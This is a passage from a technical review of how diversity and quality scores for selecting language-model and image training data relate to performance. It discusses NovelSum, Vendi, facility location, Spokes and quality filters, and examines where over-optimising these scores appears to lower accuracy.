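NovelSum(U) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/rᵢⱼ) · √σⱼ · dᵢⱼ, for all i and j in U with i ≠ j.

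Here dᵢⱼ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of examples i and j. The rank rᵢⱼ is 1 if j is the chosen example nearest to i, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on, so close neighbours count most. The density σⱼ is 1 divided by the total distance from j to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool, so distances to examples in crowded regions count for more. The reasoning is that similar-looking examples of mathematics or code can still teach different things. Unlike Vendi, NovelSum uses the pool as well as the subset.

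The pool combined three collections of chatbot conversations. The researchers built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, trained Llama-3-8B on each one, and measured performance by adding each model's standardised results on two conversation benchmarks judged by GPT-4. Some datasets were random samples from this pool or from other collections. Others were chosen by methods such as even sampling across clusters, greedy k-centre selection and greedy maximisation of facility location. To create 24 datasets with low diversity, the researchers took between 1 and 5,000 different examples and repeated them until they had 10,000.

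NovelSum had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with performance. The researchers repeated the study with Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, on 25 datasets. The table shows the average of the two correlations.

| Score | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Vendi | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |

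The 0.98 correlation is due in large part to the repetitive datasets. NovelSum scores ranged from 0, for one example repeated 10,000 times, to 0.693. But the seven methods that selected from the main pool without repetition all scored between 0.671 and 0.693, and across their average results the Pearson correlation works out at about 0.75. With only seven points, that figure is imprecise, but it is closer to the choice developers face, since most would already reject a dataset that repeats one conversation 10,000 times.

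Tuning may also have raised the correlation on Llama. NovelSum has parameters that control the two weights, and the published setting gave an average correlation on Llama at least as high as any alternative the researchers tried. The 0.90 correlation on Qwen, with the same setting, is probably a fairer estimate of how well the score works on a new model.

Yang and colleagues then optimised NovelSum directly, selecting 10,000 examples from the pool with NovelSelect, a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the example with the greatest weighted distance from those already chosen. The resulting datasets had a NovelSum of 0.762, about 10% above the highest value in the correlation study. Performance also improved, to 1.55 on the combined measure, compared with 1.35 for the best other method.

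The same experiment offers a glimpse of Vendi at fairly high values. NovelSelect's datasets had the highest Vendi score of any without repetition, just ahead of those from greedy k-centre selection, which also trained good models. The next highest came from a filter that rejects any example too similar to those already chosen, and it gave the worst performance of the seven methods. (Yang and colleagues computed a version of Vendi that gives extra weight to rare items.)

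NovelSelect's success is only one data point above the earlier range of NovelSum scores, at one subset size, and nobody knows how much higher NovelSum could go in that pool. The pool was also unusually clean. Before the study, the researchers had noticed that short conversations were often low-quality and tended to be outliers among the embeddings, so they removed everything under 256 tokens, along with mostly non-English text. This reduced the pool from 506,000 examples to 396,000.

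That cleaning matters because NovelSelect does little by itself to exclude outliers. Each greedy step uses density weights for the examples already chosen, not for the candidate, so an isolated candidate's distance from them counts in full. On an uncleaned pool, the algorithm might have picked many of the short conversations that the researchers removed.

### Topics, tags and tokens

In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) varied diversity from the lowest to the highest level each of their methods could reach. They counted topics, which they found by clustering whole texts; tags, which a language model assigned to describe parts of a text, such as its subject or intent; and distinct tokens. They made each count separately for instructions and responses, giving six kinds of diversity.

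They began with 117,000 instructions and had one language model write all the responses, to keep quality even. For each kind of diversity, they typically built seven datasets at each of three sizes and trained Llama-2-7B on each one. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained on a random set of 10,000 examples, on a scale where 50 means equally good. The table shows how many points the fitted straight line rises or falls between the lowest and highest diversity.

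| Kind of diversity | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags in instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics in responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags in responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Raising the token-diversity score of the responses improved the models, but raising that of the instructions made them worse at all three sizes, even though the pool and the model that wrote the responses stayed the same. Li and colleagues explain that fine-tuning trains the model to predict responses, so it learns more broadly from varied ones. They suspect that instructions work better when familiar wording recurs.

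These researchers did reach the highest counts that their methods could achieve, and most of the trends were still upward. But a count of topics or tags favours unusual examples less than a spectral score does. An unusual example of a topic adds no more to the count than an ordinary one, and the count stops rising once a subset covers every topic. The token counts also left out any token that appeared fewer than ten times, because such tokens were often names, loanwords or typing errors, so a subset could not raise its score by collecting rare misspellings.

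Like the study of G-Vendi, this study fits a straight line, which cannot show a peak. Seven datasets per series provide little data for fitting a more flexible curve.

### Where the relationship is weaker or changes direction

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.973 between diversity and accuracy on grade-school mathematics, but across only seven synthetic datasets. These differed in how many problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, were used as seeds for the generator. Anything else that improves with more seeds would also correlate with accuracy. However, the paper points out that the synthetic set made from all the seeds trained a better model than the original problems did, so the gain did not come simply from including more GSM8K problems.

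*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes training data in which a model solves each of 7,112 questions with many strategies, such as reasoning by analogy. The Vendi score rose with the number of strategies, and the best models tended to be trained on data with high scores, but performance did not rise every time the number of strategies increased. The small dips could be noise or the start of a plateau.

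In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) found only limited correlations between a chest X-ray classifier's performance and diversity scores computed from a dataset's images or patient records alone. A score that compares the images with a reference set correlated more strongly with performance.

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) varied diversity across almost its full range in a small artificial setting and did find a peak in performance. They trained tiny language models on 100 invented facts, each a pair of tokens inserted into sequences from ten templates. Diversity was the share of templates in which each fact appeared during training, from 10% to 90%. They tested whether a model could complete a fact in a template where it had never seen that fact.

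With too little diversity, some models never learned to do this, however long they trained. With more, the models eventually succeeded but took longer to learn the facts. An intermediate level was therefore best when training was short, while the most diverse data worked best if training went on long enough. The data contained no outliers, garbled text or wrong labels, so performance can peak at an intermediate diversity score simply because the model has too little time to learn from more varied data.

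## Experiments that push a diversity score towards its maximum

Until recently, nobody could come close to maximising the Vendi score over a large pool. At each step, the greedy algorithm computes the score that adding each remaining candidate would give. Choosing 128,000 images from ImageNet's 1.28 million this way takes about 150 billion evaluations, and each one requires a new set of eigenvalues. In May 2026, Bilmes and colleagues published a much faster way to compute the eigenvalues. They used it to build subsets with very high Vendi scores, but image classifiers trained on those subsets did badly.

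A month later, *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used another method to optimise G-Vendi when selecting pretraining text. Language models trained on that text did slightly better than models trained on randomly selected text. Choi is one of the inventors of G-Vendi.

### A faster way to update eigenvalues

Adding an example with vector x changes the matrix behind the Vendi score by a single term, xxᵀ. If λⱼ are the old eigenvalues and vⱼ is the component of x along the j-th eigenvector, the new eigenvalues are the solutions μ of

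1 + Σⱼ vⱼ² / (λⱼ − μ) = 0.

Mathematicians call this the secular equation. If the old eigenvalues all differ and no vⱼ is zero, exactly one solution lies between each neighbouring pair of old eigenvalues and one lies above the largest, so a program can search each interval separately. For example, one vector of length 1 in two dimensions gives eigenvalues of 1 and 0. Adding a second vector of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the first, gives the equation 1 + 0.25/(1 − μ) − 0.75/μ = 0, whose solutions are 0.5 and 1.5. Dividing these by 2, the number of examples, gives eigenvalues of 0.25 and 0.75, which yield the Vendi score of 1.75 for two such examples.

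For vectors of m numbers, this takes on the order of m² steps per candidate instead of m³. In tests with random vectors of 1,024 numbers, greedy maximisation ran at least 222 times faster, and about 35,000 times faster on average. The speedup shrank as the pool and the subset grew, and the largest test selected only 625 examples from 2,500, so the average probably overstates the gain on ImageNet. The method was still fast enough to use there.

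### Subsets from the lowest scores to the highest

Bilmes and colleagues represented each ImageNet photograph by a classifier's last-layer gradient, scaled to length 1 as in G-Vendi. They then built subsets of equal size in several ways, to cover as much of each score's range as possible:

- **Maximisation.** They ran a stochastic version of the greedy algorithm, which compares only a random sample of the candidates at each step. Smaller samples maximise the score less thoroughly, so varying the sample size produced a spread of high scores.
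- **Minimisation.** They ran the same procedure but added the candidate that raised the score least. Starting from a partly built random or high-scoring subset gave scores in the middle of the range.
- **Indirect sampling.** They built subsets of low, medium and high diversity much as Jung and colleagues had, using ImageNet's 1,000 class labels as the clusters.
- **Transfer.** They reused every subset optimised for one score as a test case for all the others.

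To save computation, they produced a large share of the subsets by maximising or minimising facility location, with fewer from the other scores.

They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on each subset and measured its accuracy on 50,000 held-out photographs. Within each comparison, all models used the same settings and processed the same number of images. In the main comparison, each subset contained 10% of ImageNet and each model processed 4 million images, or about 31 passes through its subset.

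### Accuracy rises with the Vendi score, then falls

Facility location had a Pearson correlation of 0.917 with accuracy, while the Vendi score had almost none. As the Vendi score increased, accuracy rose to a peak and then dropped sharply, so the rise and the drop cancelled out in the correlation. The subsets made by maximising the Vendi score were past the peak. Training noise is an unlikely cause, because different random subsets gave very similar accuracies. The same pattern appeared with subsets of 5% and 20%.

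They also computed Vendi on unscaled gradients, which give more weight to images that the classifier gets badly wrong. This version correlated negatively with accuracy, and the subsets that maximised it were close to the bottom of the accuracy range.

The researchers then repeated the comparison using subsets with equal numbers of images from each class. Facility location's correlation with performance was 0.930, but every spectral score had a strongly negative correlation, because balancing the classes had removed the range where performance rises with the score.

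This suggests that accuracy first rose with the Vendi score mostly because the subsets covered more classes. A subset full of similar images misses many classes, so it gets a low score and trains a poor classifier. Once every subset covers all 1,000 classes equally, the score can rise further only if the images within each class become more varied, and on ImageNet that was associated with lower accuracy. A balanced random subset might therefore already be at or past the peak.

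Facility location did not show the same decline, even when the researchers maximised it. In another experiment, they used class-balanced subsets and varied the training budget from 250,000 to 32 million images. At every budget, classifiers trained on 5% subsets with high facility location scores performed better than those trained on 20% subsets with low scores.

The researchers compared images from subsets with high and low facility location scores in three classes: accordion, maracas and stretcher. In the high-scoring subsets, the labelled object was usually large and central. The low-scoring subsets had more crowded scenes and apparent labelling errors, such as a wheelchair labelled as a stretcher. The researchers picked these classes because the differences were easy to see. Because the comparison uses facility location scores, it doesn't show whether maximising Vendi also collects mislabelled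 images.

Two features of the study favour facility location. Many of the subsets came from optimising that score, so they varied widely on it, and a wide range of scores tends to increase a correlation. The scores also started from the same gradients but measured similarity differently, with a Gaussian kernel for facility location and dot products for the spectral scores. The gap between correlations of 0.917 and roughly zero may therefore exaggerate the difference between the scores. Neither feature explains why the subsets that maximised Vendi trained poor classifiers.

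### Coverage of rooms and newsgroups

In two more tests, Bilmes and colleagues trained no model and measured only how many categories a subset covered. In one, the task was to choose 356 photographs from a pool of Airbnb photographs of 356 different rooms, showing as many of the rooms as possible. Maximising facility location covered 317 rooms, the log-determinant 254 and Vendi 245.

The Vendi score's correlation with the number of rooms covered was about 0.84, which would usually count as good support for a proxy. But the subsets with the highest Vendi scores covered fewer rooms than some with slightly lower scores, a decline that the correlation over the whole range did not show.

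The other test used posts from 20 online newsgroups, in subsets of 20 or 40 posts. Facility location had a correlation of about 0.95 with the number of newsgroups covered, and Vendi had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.88. The researchers describe a decline at high Vendi scores for the Airbnb photographs but not for the newsgroups.

On the Airbnb pool, the researchers also replaced dot products with a Gaussian kernel. Coverage rose from 245 rooms to 274 with Vendi, and from 254 to 278 with the log-determinant. They therefore suggest that the decline on ImageNet may occur because dot products limit the number of independent directions.

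The Airbnb result only weakly supports that idea. Its vectors had 1,260 numbers and its subsets only 356 photographs, so every photograph could have its own direction. Some other property of the Gaussian kernel must have helped. The limit could matter on ImageNet, where the subsets are far larger, but the researchers did not try the Gaussian kernel there because the fast eigenvalue update works only with dot products.

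### Mixed methods on the falling side

Bilmes and colleagues attribute the strong correlations that Jung and colleagues found with G-Vendi to indirect sampling. They argue that it produced only subsets on the rising side of the peak, and the trend among those subsets doesn't show what happens past it.

The explanation fits the ImageNet curve, but the falling side of that curve mixes subsets built by maximising Vendi with subsets built by maximising facility location. Suppose the facility location subsets have fairly high Vendi scores and excellent accuracy, while the Vendi subsets have even higher scores and mediocre accuracy. A line through both groups would slope downwards even if maximising Vendi more thoroughly had no effect on accuracy among the Vendi subsets.

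The published correlations pool all the methods, and the researchers give no separate figure for the subsets made by maximising Vendi. Their results show that the subsets with the highest Vendi scores were worse training sets than some with lower scores, but not that each further increase in optimisation pressure reduced accuracy.

The evidence is stronger for Vendi on unscaled gradients. Pushing this score towards its maximum gave subsets near the bottom of the whole accuracy range, below even random subsets, which had middling accuracy, as well as the excellent ones that facility location found. Random selection applies no optimisation pressure, so accuracy must have fallen somewhere between no pressure and the maximum.

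The researchers did not maximise three of the other spectral scores on ImageNet, because tuning the scores' settings would have taken too much compute. In the plots for these scores, performance also rises and then falls as the score increases, but the subsets plotted were all built by other means. Maximising these scores directly is predicted to produce subsets on the falling side, but this has not been tested on ImageNet.

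The explanation also applies a finding about photographs to mathematical reasoning. ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, so sampling evenly across them gives something close to a random subset. Jung and colleagues sampled across clusters in a pool of generated problems, where the clusters could differ greatly in size, so their high-diversity subsets may have exceeded random ones in diversity by a wider margin. Nobody has shown that performance peaks at some level of diversity in that pool, or where those subsets would sit relative to such a peak.

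### Spokes: optimising G-Vendi for pretraining

Lee and colleagues avoid the search over subsets by giving every document a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. With zᵢ for document i's gradient, compressed and scaled as in G-Vendi, the method computes the Vendi score from the eigenvalues of

ρ(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

It then looks for the weights that maximise

α log Q(w) + (1 − α) log Vendi(w),

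where Q(w) is the weighted average of the documents' quality scores, which come from a classifier of educational value. Setting α = 0 optimises diversity alone.

At each step, the algorithm calculates, for each document, the rate at which the objective would rise if that document's weight increased. It multiplies each weight by an exponential of its rate, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. When α = 0, the rate for document i is −zᵢᵀ(log ρ)zᵢ − 1, which is largest for documents whose gradients point in directions that currently carry little weight. The algorithm usually needs fewer than 20 steps, and then keeps the k documents with the largest weights.

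The objective is concave in the weights, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. The last step, which applies a cut-off to the weights, handles duplicates more crudely than greedy selection does. Two identical documents with the same starting weight and quality score always have equal weights, so the method keeps both or neither unless they tie at the cut-off. Greedy selection would take one, after which the other would add much less value.

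The researchers also saved time by computing gradients for only the last two layers of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. In a check on 100 documents, the resulting similarities had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with those from full gradients.

They applied the method to two collections of web text, the heavily filtered DCLM and the more lightly filtered FineWeb. For each selection method, they trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, about half of the pool. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

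| Selection method | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Removing near-duplicates by embedding | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Spokes, diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality classifier, top half | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Spokes, diversity and quality | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Optimising diversity alone beat random selection by 0.4 points on DCLM and 0.5 on FineWeb. Adding the quality term raised these gains to 1.5 and 1.4 points.

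Lee and colleagues report one result for each combination of method and collection, with no repeat runs or error bars. The individual benchmarks give some idea of how reliable the averages are. The next table shows the change from random selection, in points.

| Benchmark | DCLM, diversity only | DCLM, with quality | FineWeb, diversity only | FineWeb, with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +3.7 | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
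| MMLU | +0.3 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | +1.5 | +3.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| ARC-Easy | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| PIQA | 0.0 | −1.6 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Social IQa | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| BoolQ | −0.9 | +2.8 | −6.6 | −0.4 |
| WinoGrande | +0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | +1.2 | +2.0 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | −2.4 | +3.1 | +6.9 | +2.7 |

On DCLM, almost all of the gain from diversity alone comes from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a description. Without HellaSwag, the average gain is about 0.01 points. On FineWeb, a gain of 6.9 points on one benchmark roughly offsets a loss of 6.6 points on another.

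Treating the ten benchmarks as a random sample of possible tasks gives standard errors of about 0.5 and 1.1 points for these two average gains, roughly as large as the gains or larger. With the quality term, the gains are more than three times their standard errors, and eight of the ten benchmarks improved on each collection. These calculations do not include variation between training runs, which could add to the uncertainty.

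The evidence that diversity alone helped is weak, but there is stronger evidence that adding it to a quality score helped, at least compared with random selection. It is fairly clear that optimising G-Vendi while keeping half the pool did not cause a collapse like the one on ImageNet.

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* describes a later experiment that also found gains from diversity. It used a greedy algorithm to select web text that raised the log-determinant, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens. Random selection gave an average accuracy of 47.66% on seven benchmarks. Diverse selection gave 48.17% when it kept half the pool and 48.91% when it kept 40%, so stricter selection helped over this range. But the algorithm worked in batches of 1,024 documents and had to keep the same share of each, so it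 could not fill the training set with the oddest documents in the whole pool. Keeping half the pool raised the Vendi score on embeddings only from 168 to 204.

### Why the results might differ

**The fraction kept** is the most persuasive explanation. If a share p of a pool is harmful and a selection method keeps a fraction f, the harmful share of the subset can be at most p/f, or 100% if that is smaller. Suppose 5% of a pool is harmful. A method that keeps half the pool can at worst double the harmful share to 10%, while one that keeps a tenth can raise it to 50%. Bilmes and colleagues kept between 5% and 20% of ImageNet, while the text experiments kept 40% or 50% of their pools.

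Keeping half the pool also limits the score. Selection by Spokes raised the average G-Vendi score of the training batches from 315 to 520. When Lee and colleagues used the same approach to pick only 500,000 documents from DCLM's 173 million, the score was about 804, which is 489 points above that of a random sample. This is much closer to G-Vendi's ceiling of 1,024. They did not train a model on this selection, so their results don't show how a model performs at such scores.

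The relaxed optimiser may also have stopped short of the peak. It keeps the documents with the largest weights without checking them against one another, so greedy selection might reach a higher score with the same number of documents. But the optimiser's score of 520 could also be close to the highest possible for half of the pool. Running both algorithms on the same pool would show how much of the shortfall comes from the optimiser, and would not require training any models.

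**Pool cleanliness** clearly matters in theory. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, analyse a linear model trained on real examples plus generated ones that may have wrong labels. Consider one direction in the space of examples, and let s be the share of the information about that direction that comes from generated examples. If generated labels have the same random noise as real ones but also a systematic error, the reduction in the model's expected squared error is proportional to

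σ²s − η²s²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and η measures the systematic error relative to the amount of real data. When η is zero, more coverage always helps. When η² is greater than σ²/2, the benefit peaks at s = σ²/(2η²) and then declines. If η equals σ, for instance, the best share is one half, and if generated examples supply nearly all the information, they bring almost no benefit.

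The same researchers tested this on real photographs whose labels came from models of varying accuracy. As the labels got worse, the best number of photographs to add fell. A rule based only on the photographs would have added all of them every time, because changing the labels does not change the photographs' diversity.

Ba and colleagues' experiment on mathematical reasoning is closer to the setting in which Jung and colleagues validated G-Vendi. Ba's team selected 128 worked solutions from a pool of 4,096, only 65% of which were verified as correct, and fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on them. Selecting for Vendi or G-Vendi gave lower accuracy than the best rival method, which reached 86.07%. Ba and colleagues' measure of coverage gave 85.19%, and combining it with an estimate of whether each solution would help the model raised that to 87.34%. These results favour checking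 the solutions as well as their diversity, but they don't demonstrate over-optimisation, which would require comparing high-scoring subsets with lower-scoring ones.

Cleanliness alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the decline occurred in ImageNet, the more carefully curated pool. People assembled and labelled ImageNet for classification, while FineWeb is lightly filtered web text. Cleanliness probably matters in combination with the fraction of data kept. NovelSelect kept only about 2.5% of its pool and still improved performance, but Yang and colleagues had cleaned the pool first, and NovelSelect maximises a different score from Vendi.

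**The type of task** also differs. ImageNet's test photographs resemble its training photographs, so a subset that represents the pool should also suit the test. Facility location rewards such subsets. Language benchmarks differ more from ordinary web pages, so unusual documents may help with them. The mathematics results of Jung and colleagues are consistent with this, since extra diversity helped more reliably on unseen benchmarks than on in-distribution ones.

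In the log-determinant experiment on web text, the better selection method also depended on the target. A quality filter that kept 40% of the pool gave higher average accuracy than diverse selection, 50.21% against 48.91%. On code, the model trained on diverse text did better, with a loss of 2.56 bits per byte against 2.67 for the model trained on filtered text.

**Training length** is a less likely cause. In the artificial setting of Behnia and colleagues, the most diverse data only needed more training steps to catch up. But on ImageNet, Vendi remained a poor predictor whether the models processed 1, 2 or 4 million images. The runs with up to 32 million images used only random subsets and subsets chosen by facility location, so the subsets that maximise Vendi could still catch up with longer training.

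### Experiments that could decide

Bilmes and colleagues already have ImageNet subsets for which they maximised the Vendi score to different degrees. Plotting accuracy against the score for those subsets alone would show whether stronger maximisation lowers accuracy, independently of the comparison with facility location. Of the possible checks, this one takes the least compute because it needs no new training.

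To test their account of the earlier correlations, someone could run the fast greedy algorithm on the 1.5 million mathematics problems that Jung and colleagues used. They would select subsets of 10,000 problems at several levels of G-Vendi, up to the highest the algorithm can reach, and train the same one-billion-parameter model on each. If the best of the original 300 subsets outperformed the new ones with higher scores, that would be direct evidence of a peak in language-model reasoning. If performance kept rising with the score, the ImageNet result would look specific to its task or its pool. Repeating the experiment with known wrong solutions added to the pool would show whether errors move the peak to a lower score.

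The most useful pretraining experiment would vary the fraction of documents that Spokes keeps, for example 50%, 25%, 10% and 3%. Each model would still train on 100 billion tokens, so the smaller selections would repeat their documents more often. Each Spokes selection would need a random selection of the same size as a control, to separate the effect of diversity from that of repetition.

Lee and colleagues report about 576 GPU-hours per training run, so three runs of every selection and control would take about 14,000 GPU-hours. If the fraction of data kept explains the disagreement, Spokes should lose its advantage over random selection as that fraction shrinks, and sooner on FineWeb than on the more heavily filtered DCLM.

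## Experiments that tighten a quality filter step by step

A developer can optimise a quality score much further than a diversity score, and with far less effort. A quality filter scores each document separately, so the developer only has to raise the threshold. OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of its web text this way for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In 2021, Gao tested the assumption behind such strict filters, that discarding more of the lowest-scoring text always leaves better training data.

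### Accuracy rises, then falls

Gao's classifier estimated the probability that a document came from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and not from raw Common Crawl. The filter copied GPT-3's, which gives even low-scoring documents some chance of survival. For each document, it draws a random number τ from a Pareto distribution with parameter α, and keeps the document if τ > 1 − score. If the distribution starts at zero (otherwise the filter could keep everything), a document with score s survives with probability

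1 / (2 − s)ᵅ.

The filter always keeps a document that scores 1. It keeps a document that scores 0 half the time at α = 1, but only 1 time in 256 at α = 8.

Gao chose six values of α, which discarded 41%, 64%, 76%, 83%, 88% and 93% of documents. For each value, Gao filtered enough raw Common Crawl to fill a 40-gigabyte training set. Gao then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on these sets for the same number of steps and tested them on 13 tasks.

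Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Accuracy on several tasks stayed near chance or varied too much to show a trend, but most of the other tasks showed the same rise and fall. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not give the best model.

The peak also came at a different strictness for PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, than for LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a novel. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, dropped much more abruptly than on other tasks.

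Gao's error bars cover only chance variation from the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. Agreement between tasks doesn't fully make up for this, because the tasks were all run on the same models, so one unlucky training run could lower many scores at once.

### What the filter removed

Gao suspected that the filter was discarding good text that didn't look like OpenWebText2. To check, Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from OpenWebText pages, and used it to measure how book-like each filtered training set was on average. If stricter filtering selected for quality in general, it should have made the sets more book-like by removing web junk, which is unlike books.

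The measure stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then declined sharply. In a similar test with abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, the decline came earlier.

Both declines came before the drop on the related task. The gap was about 20 percentage points of discarded documents for books and LAMBADA, and small for PubMed and PubMedQA. Gao attributes the delay to differences between the tasks and the text collections. Another possibility is that the benefit of removing junk offset the harm from losing book-like text for a while.

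The second classifier was trained only to separate books from OpenWebText, so its scores for advertising or garbled text are partly arbitrary. Almost by definition, it will rate a training set as less book-like as the set becomes more like OpenWebText. The test is therefore good evidence that the filter narrowed the mixture of text, but a poor measure of how much book-like text remained.

### Regressional or extremal?

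Gao calls the decline regressional Goodhart, but ordinary random error in the score would only flatten the curve. The heavy-tailed errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed could cause a decline, because a few worthless documents with extremely high scores would make up a growing share of the strictest selections. Gao did not look for such documents, and the domain test found a systematic shift towards one kind of text.

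Extremal Goodhart fits that shift better. Much of the lowest-scoring text in Common Crawl is junk, so at first a higher score usually means a better document. Once most of the junk is gone, the score mainly ranks decent documents by how closely they resemble pages that people share on Reddit, so a chapter of a novel scores lower than a news article. The relationship between score and usefulness changes within the range of the filter, and this kind of change defines extremal Goodhart.

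Even that label is incomplete, because Manheim and Garrabrant's set-up gives each item a value of its own. A chapter of fiction and a news article may be equally good training documents, and the harm may come from having hardly any fiction left after filtering.

### A case where filtering mostly helped

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, judged quality filters more favourably. They started from C4, a version of Common Crawl that other researchers had already cleared of much unusable text. Their classifier, which Google had used for its PaLM model, scored documents by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each filtered version, then fine-tuned and tested it on question-answering datasets from several domains.

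The table shows the percentage change in performance from a model trained on all of C4.

| Share of C4 kept | All questions | Academic | Biomedical | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | +6.4 | +6.1 | −2.2 |
| 84% | +1.0 | −0.3 | +3.7 | −4.0 |
| 73% | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| 46% | +0.7 | +0.8 | +1.7 | −6.7 |
| 73%, with the highest-scoring text removed | −3.1 | −2.7 | −2.2 | +2.1 |

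On average, every ordinary filter beat no filter at all, even though the model had less text to learn from. But the lightest filter gave the largest gain, so this curve also rises and then falls. It peaks with only 9% of the text discarded, far less than at any setting Gao tried. This may be because C4 had already been cleaned, which left less junk for the filter to remove. Longpre and colleagues also did not hold dataset size fixed, so the shrinking datasets could have contributed.

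The results for books complicate Gao's account. The classifier's reference texts included books, and it rated a separate collection of books among the highest-quality sources. Yet every filter that removed low-scoring text made the model worse at questions about books, while removing the highest-scoring text made it better. Academic and biomedical text got low scores, but the model's performance on questions in those fields improved most with the lightest filter. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a text's characteristics do not predict which tasks a filter will help.

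The peak depended on the target here too. Models' ability to recognise toxic language was still improving at the strictest threshold.

### Top-scored text against random text

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, found a case where selecting the highest-scoring text was worse than not selecting at all. A language model rated sample documents from 0 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as coherence, depth of knowledge and factual accuracy. Because many of these ratings rise and fall together, the researchers used principal component analysis to replace them with uncorrelated combinations, called components. They trained a small model to predict each of the first four components from a document's text, then averaged the four predictions into a single score.

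The training data came from Nemotron-CC, a large collection of web text and synthetic documents. Each selection method supplied 100 billion tokens to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was then tested on five benchmarks. The top-scored selection was the 100 billion tokens with the highest average score. The wider selection was a random 100 billion tokens from the top 700 billion.

| Training data | Published average | Average of the five published task scores |
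|---|---|---|
| Top-scored | 0.586 | 0.600 |
| Sampled from a wider range | 0.637 | 0.623 |
| Random | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Top-scored on each component (ODiS) | 0.660 | 0.663 |

The two columns should be identical, but in three rows the published average does not match the average of the task scores. ODiS ranks first and top-scored data rank last on either calculation, but whether sampling from a wider range beats random selection depends on which figures are right.

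The decline was not uniform across benchmarks. Compared with random text, the top-scored text raised accuracy by 2.1 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and made no difference on PIQA. It lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on HellaSwag and by 13.6 on Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations. Without Social IQa, the average deficit is only about 0.6 points.

ODiS, the researchers' remedy, splits the token budget equally among the four components and selects the documents that score highest on each. Only about 2% of the selected text was chosen for more than one component. Average accuracy generally rose with the number of components, from 0.571 with one to 0.617 with two, 0.626 with three, 0.656 with four and 0.665 with six.

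He and colleagues attribute the failure of top-scored text to a loss of diversity. They embedded 1,000 random texts from selections of different sizes and found that the embeddings were closer together in the smaller, higher-scoring selections. The texts ODiS selected were more spread out than even those in a larger selection based on the average score.

This shows that diversity and performance fell together, but not that one caused the other. Sampling from the top 700 billion tokens increases diversity but also lowers the average score. ODiS has the same ambiguity, because a document that ranks at the top on one component can be mediocre on the other three. If the average score misjudged which documents were useful, relying on it less would also help.

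### Better benchmarks, worse loss on the reference text

As a filter gets stricter, performance can peak on one target but not on another. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025, first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from RedPajama-V2. The pool has 32 trillion tokens, so even the strictest selections were large enough to train on without repetition. The researchers compared classifiers based on five reference collections, and for each one they measured the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the reference collection.

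With four of the five collections, accuracy generally kept improving as the filter became stricter. The exception was OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, where accuracy dipped at the strictest settings. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the selected documents had become too specialised.

As the filter tightened, however, loss on the reference collection fell at first and then rose for every collection except the one made from ARC-Easy questions. For two collections, strict filtering produced a model that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

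That seems odd for a filter that selects documents resembling the reference text. The explanation lies in how an ideal classifier scores a document x:

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x)),

where p_ref(x) and p_pool(x) are the probabilities of drawing x from the reference collection and from the pool. The score depends on the ratio of the two, not on how common such documents are in the reference collection. Suppose that recipes make up 10% of the reference collection and 5% of the pool, while chemistry problems make up 1% and 0.1%. Recipes score about 0.67 and chemistry problems about 0.91. A strict enough filter keeps only chemistry problems, although the reference collection contains ten times as many recipes.

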